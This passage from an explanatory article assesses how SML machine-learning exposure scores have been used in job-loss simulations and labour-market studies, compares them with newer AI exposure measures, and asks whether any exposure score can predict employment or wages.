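Researchers have used SML scores to simulate job losses, to describe who holds the most exposed jobs, and to explain which firms advertise for AI staff. Only the last compares the scores with hiring, and most of that hiring took place before the raters began scoring.

### Three uses of the scores

The simulation in *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) uses a network of 464 occupations, built from US survey data on job changes between 2010 and 2017. In each step of about seven weeks, some workers lose their jobs, some vacancies open, and each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy, usually in their old occupation or one that people often move to from it.

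To add automation, the researchers divided each occupation's SML score by 5 and treated the result as the share of the occupation's working hours that machines would take over, mostly within about ten years. They then shortened everyone's hours to keep the total number of jobs constant, which moved jobs from high-scoring occupations to low-scoring ones.

Machinists and avionics technicians both had a value of 0.70, which corresponds to an SML of 3.5. Yet long-term unemployment rose slightly among machinists and fell by more than 20% among avionics technicians. Workers in the two occupations can move to different jobs and face different competitors for the jobs they have. The researchers concluded that machinists were the better group to retrain.

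Total unemployment hardly changed when the team used SML scores, but it rose from about 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% when they used older estimates by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne had asked experts whether machines could entirely take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702. Their probabilities run from almost 0 to almost 1, whereas half of all occupations have an SML score between 3.40 and 3.50.

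If the average score is 3.47, machines do 69.4% of the hours people used to work. An occupation with a score of 3.40 loses 68% of its hours, and one with 3.50 loses 70%. Once everyone works shorter hours, the lower-scoring occupation has about 5% more jobs than before and the higher-scoring one about 2% fewer. Unemployment stays flat because the scores are so close together and because of how the researchers chose to convert them. They acknowledged that SML estimates what is technically possible, and that they read it as a share of jobs only for simplicity.

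In the Institute for Work & Health's *Machine learning and the labour market* (2024), Arif Jetha and colleagues matched SML scores to 512 occupations in Canadian labour-force surveys from 2013 to 2019 and 2022. They classed occupations in the top tenth of scores (at least 3.597) as highly exposed and those in the bottom tenth (at most 3.351) as having low exposure. About 1.9 million people, or 12% of workers, had highly exposed jobs, and 744,250 (4.7%) had jobs with low exposure.

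| Share of workers who | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| are women | 63.4% | 40.1% |
| are in the top quarter of earners | 12% | 35% |
| have jobs that need the least training | 73.9% | 20.7% |

Women with a degree above a bachelor's had 64% higher odds of having a low-exposure job than the least educated women, while men with such a degree had 20% lower odds than the least educated men.

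These figures show who would be affected if SML scores were accurate, but they don't test whether the scores are accurate. The two cutoffs are only a quarter of a point apart on a five-point scale. Jetha and colleagues also describe the high group as the occupations with the greatest proportion of suitable tasks, but an average score doesn't show what proportion of an occupation's tasks are suitable.

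Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo came closer to testing this in 2022, using US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They measured firms' exposure to AI in three ways, including SML. According to the summary in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, highly exposed firms advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs. A measure by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans predicted the growth in AI advertisements somewhat better than SML did.

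This supports SML as a rough guide to where firms took up the AI of the 2010s. But the scores date from 2018 and the advertisements from 2010 to 2018, so the match between them doesn't show how well the scores would have forecast the next eight years. Fewer advertisements at exposed firms also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall, since other firms may have hired more.

### SML beside later measures

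Since 2018, researchers have measured exposure in several other ways:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked about 2,000 online workers whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could be used for each of 52 human abilities listed in O*NET. They then scored occupations by the abilities they require.
- Michael Webb (2020) took pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions.
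- Eloundou and colleagues, besides rating how much time LLMs could save, had GPT-4 rate how much of each task an LLM could do alone, from 0 to 1.
- Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured what people already do with Claude. A task scores above 0 only if their data contain at least 100 uses of Claude for it and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as feasible for LLMs. It scores 0.5 if people use Claude purely as an assistant, rising to 1 if they always hand the task over.

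In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (July 2026), Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz compared SML with these four measures and with Frey and Osborne's. They also built their own measure from 1.9 million queries that people sent to Claude in one week of August 2025. They assumed that AI could do 50% to 80% of the most heavily queried tasks, or 40% where people mainly used Claude as an assistant. For the 85% of tasks with no queries, they assumed 5%. They averaged the result with a coarser estimate from ChatGPT data, which gave a mean exposure of 23.6% per occupation.

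They then put all seven measures on a common scale and plotted each against the others. SML corresponded very little with any of them. It had no visible relation to median salaries in 2022, whereas their own measure and those of Webb, Felten and Eloundou all rose with pay. SML scores fell slightly as work became more complex, and their averages were nearly the same for manual, scientific, artistic, social, business and clerical jobs.

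del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, put numbers on the relation with pay:

| Measure | Main source of the scores | Correlation with log median wage |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts' views of whole occupations | −0.56 |
| SML | Crowd ratings of work activities | −0.07 |
| Webb | AI patents | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings of what LLMs can do | 0.42 |
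| Felten and colleagues | Crowd ratings of abilities | 0.54 |

The figure for SML is statistically significant, but it means wages account for only about half of 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 29% for Felten's measure. Both comparisons cite the 2018 version of SML. Scores in the 2019 version fall more steeply as pay rises, so they would probably differ even more from the newer measures.

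Low agreement with other measures does not prove SML wrong, since some of the agreement among those measures comes from shared inputs. Steele and Cruz's measure has a correlation of 0.89 with Massenkoff and McCrory's, but both use Claude data. Massenkoff and McCrory also use Eloundou's ratings as a filter. Shared inputs are a less likely explanation for the agreement between Felten's scores and Eloundou's, because different raters answered different questions, Felten's about 52 abilities and Eloundou's about some 19,000 tasks.

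Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021) found in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* that SML scores were correlated with their count of patents for digital technologies, though with many exceptions. They suggested using patents to show which technology already exists and SML to show what ML might eventually do.

Steele and Cruz recommend that people choosing careers use an average of five measures, and they kept SML in it so that no single set of assumptions would dominate. Averaging works well when measures of the same thing have separate errors. If SML measures something else, a fifth of the average describes suitability for an older technology. Leaving out both SML and Frey and Osborne's measure changed the averages for broad groups of jobs only slightly.

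### Which of the rubric's assumptions still hold?

Work scores lower on the rubric if it needs abstract reasoning, long-term planning or wide-ranging conversation. None of these is beyond AI in late 2026. The 2026 rating instructions in *Who Counts as Exposed?* assume an AI agent that can reason, plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. Steele and Cruz note that Claude became much better at coding on its own in early 2026, and programming requires both abstract reasoning and planning. Conversation had stopped being a barrier by August 2025, when teaching and advising were already among the most common uses of Claude.

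An invented example shows how much these assumptions can affect a score. One activity rates 1 on the four statements about abstract reasoning, long-term planning, complex outputs and conversation, and 4 on the other 19, so its SML is 80 ÷ 23, or 3.48. A clerical activity that rates 4 on everything scores 4.00. Without the four outdated statements, both score 4.00. The original gap of 0.52 is nearly five times the standard deviation of occupation scores, so removing those statements would move a job made up of activities like the first from the middle of the ranking to the top.

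Felten's measure gives a lot of weight to verbal and explanatory abilities, and genetic counsellors have the highest exposure on it. In the SML rubric, long conversations and a duty to explain decisions lower a task's score. Well-paid professional jobs tend to involve more conversation and explanation, which probably accounts for much of why the two measures differ over pay.

The need for data has also changed, because an LLM has already learned from a vast amount of text and can attempt many tasks for which nobody has collected labelled examples. But it may still need access to a firm's records and software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* puts tasks that depend on this access in a separate class. The index counts more or fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues did, depending on how much credit that class receives. The researchers think no data can settle how much credit to give it.

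Under the 2026 instructions, a task has no exposure if it is mostly physical or requires someone to be there in person, so massage therapists would still rank low.

The case for clear feedback is less certain. Programming is one of the most common uses of LLMs, and programmers can often run code to check whether it works. Rock told the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin that language models help him build economic theory but occasionally make terrible mistakes, so he has to check their work. A tool like this saves the most time when its work is quick to check. In the Claude data, the tasks that people most clearly preferred to get help with rather than hand over were mainly teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, and few of these have a quick test of success.

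But people do use AI heavily for those tasks. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online freelance platforms, even though the quality of an article can't be tested automatically. More than 70% of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks, so there are few with unclear goals to compare them with. Being able to check the output seems to affect how much of a task people delegate to AI more than it affects whether AI can help. This is tentative, because the Claude data mix personal use with work.

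The role of tolerance for error is also unsettled. Steele and Cruz suggest that SML scores fall with complexity because the rubric marks down high-stakes tasks, whereas newer measures do not. But only one of the printed statements concerns tolerance for error and several concern reasoning and planning, so reasoning and planning probably explain more of the fall. Lower scores for high-stakes tasks could still prove right if society insists on human oversight of the most serious decisions.

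### Can any exposure score predict jobs or wages?

Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that exposure scores are not designed to predict "economically meaningful outcomes like wages or employment", and he thinks people should not expect them to. He regards exposure as a measure of risk in the financial sense, where the result may be good or bad, and rejects the slogan that exposed workers are "hosed". But he thinks the LLM scores helped to show where people would start using the technology.

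He also said that researchers have to update a rubric and run it again whenever AI gains a new kind of ability. He thought reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had arguably made this necessary even for the 2023 scores. Because he had already been through the exercise twice, he had no plans to do it again himself.

Exposure alone cannot predict whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall. A score for the task of handing out cash, for example, could not have predicted both the growth and the later decline in the number of US bank tellers. Cash machines took over a central part of tellers' work, yet the number of tellers grew between 1975 and 2010 because banks opened more branches and had tellers sell financial products. Steele and Cruz point out that the number then fell by two-thirds after customers moved to banking by phone.

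David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that automating the expert part of a job lets more people do it, which raises employment and lowers wages, and that automating the inexpert part has the opposite effects. Wages could therefore move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same SML score, if the high-scoring tasks are expert work in one and inexpert work in the other.

Some measures do correlate with later employment. Meindl and colleagues found that US occupations with more exposure to digital patents tended to have slower job growth between 2012 and 2018. Adding patent exposure to a model with education, wages and industry modestly raised the share of variation it explained, from 8.3% to 11.7%. Patents from 1992 were the best predictors. If technologies take 20 years to affect employment, five years may be too soon to judge a score, but after 20 years the tasks in the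 job will have changed too.

Morgan Frank, who worked on that study, has since compared about ten exposure measures in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, a paper in *PNAS Nexus*. Such a result is compatible with Rock's point about design, because a score can predict outcomes it wasn't designed to predict. But Rock and his hosts agreed that the existing measures differ greatly, so if one of them, or a combination, predicted unemployment risk, that would not show that SML does too.

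In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for AI's effects in US payroll records, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and Anthropic's data on Claude use instead of SML. They found that employment had fallen by up to 13% among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to full automation. This is the most direct sign so far that an exposure measure can identify jobs in decline.

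Later studies have questioned whether AI caused the fall in entry-level employment. Lambert and Schindler (2026), whose work Steele and Cruz summarise, examined vacancies and new hires in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. Firms find it more expensive to train junior staff remotely. Jobs that people can do remotely are largely the ones that generative AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two, so a score may predict the fall even if AI did not cause it.

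Other results conflict with the payroll study more directly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. A June 2026 study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs looked at nearly 22,000 firms and found that the third that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level jobs. But these firms spent an average of only $33 per employee per month on AI, and Steele and Cruz doubt that so little spending could have caused so much hiring. Firms that were already growing may have been quicker to buy AI.
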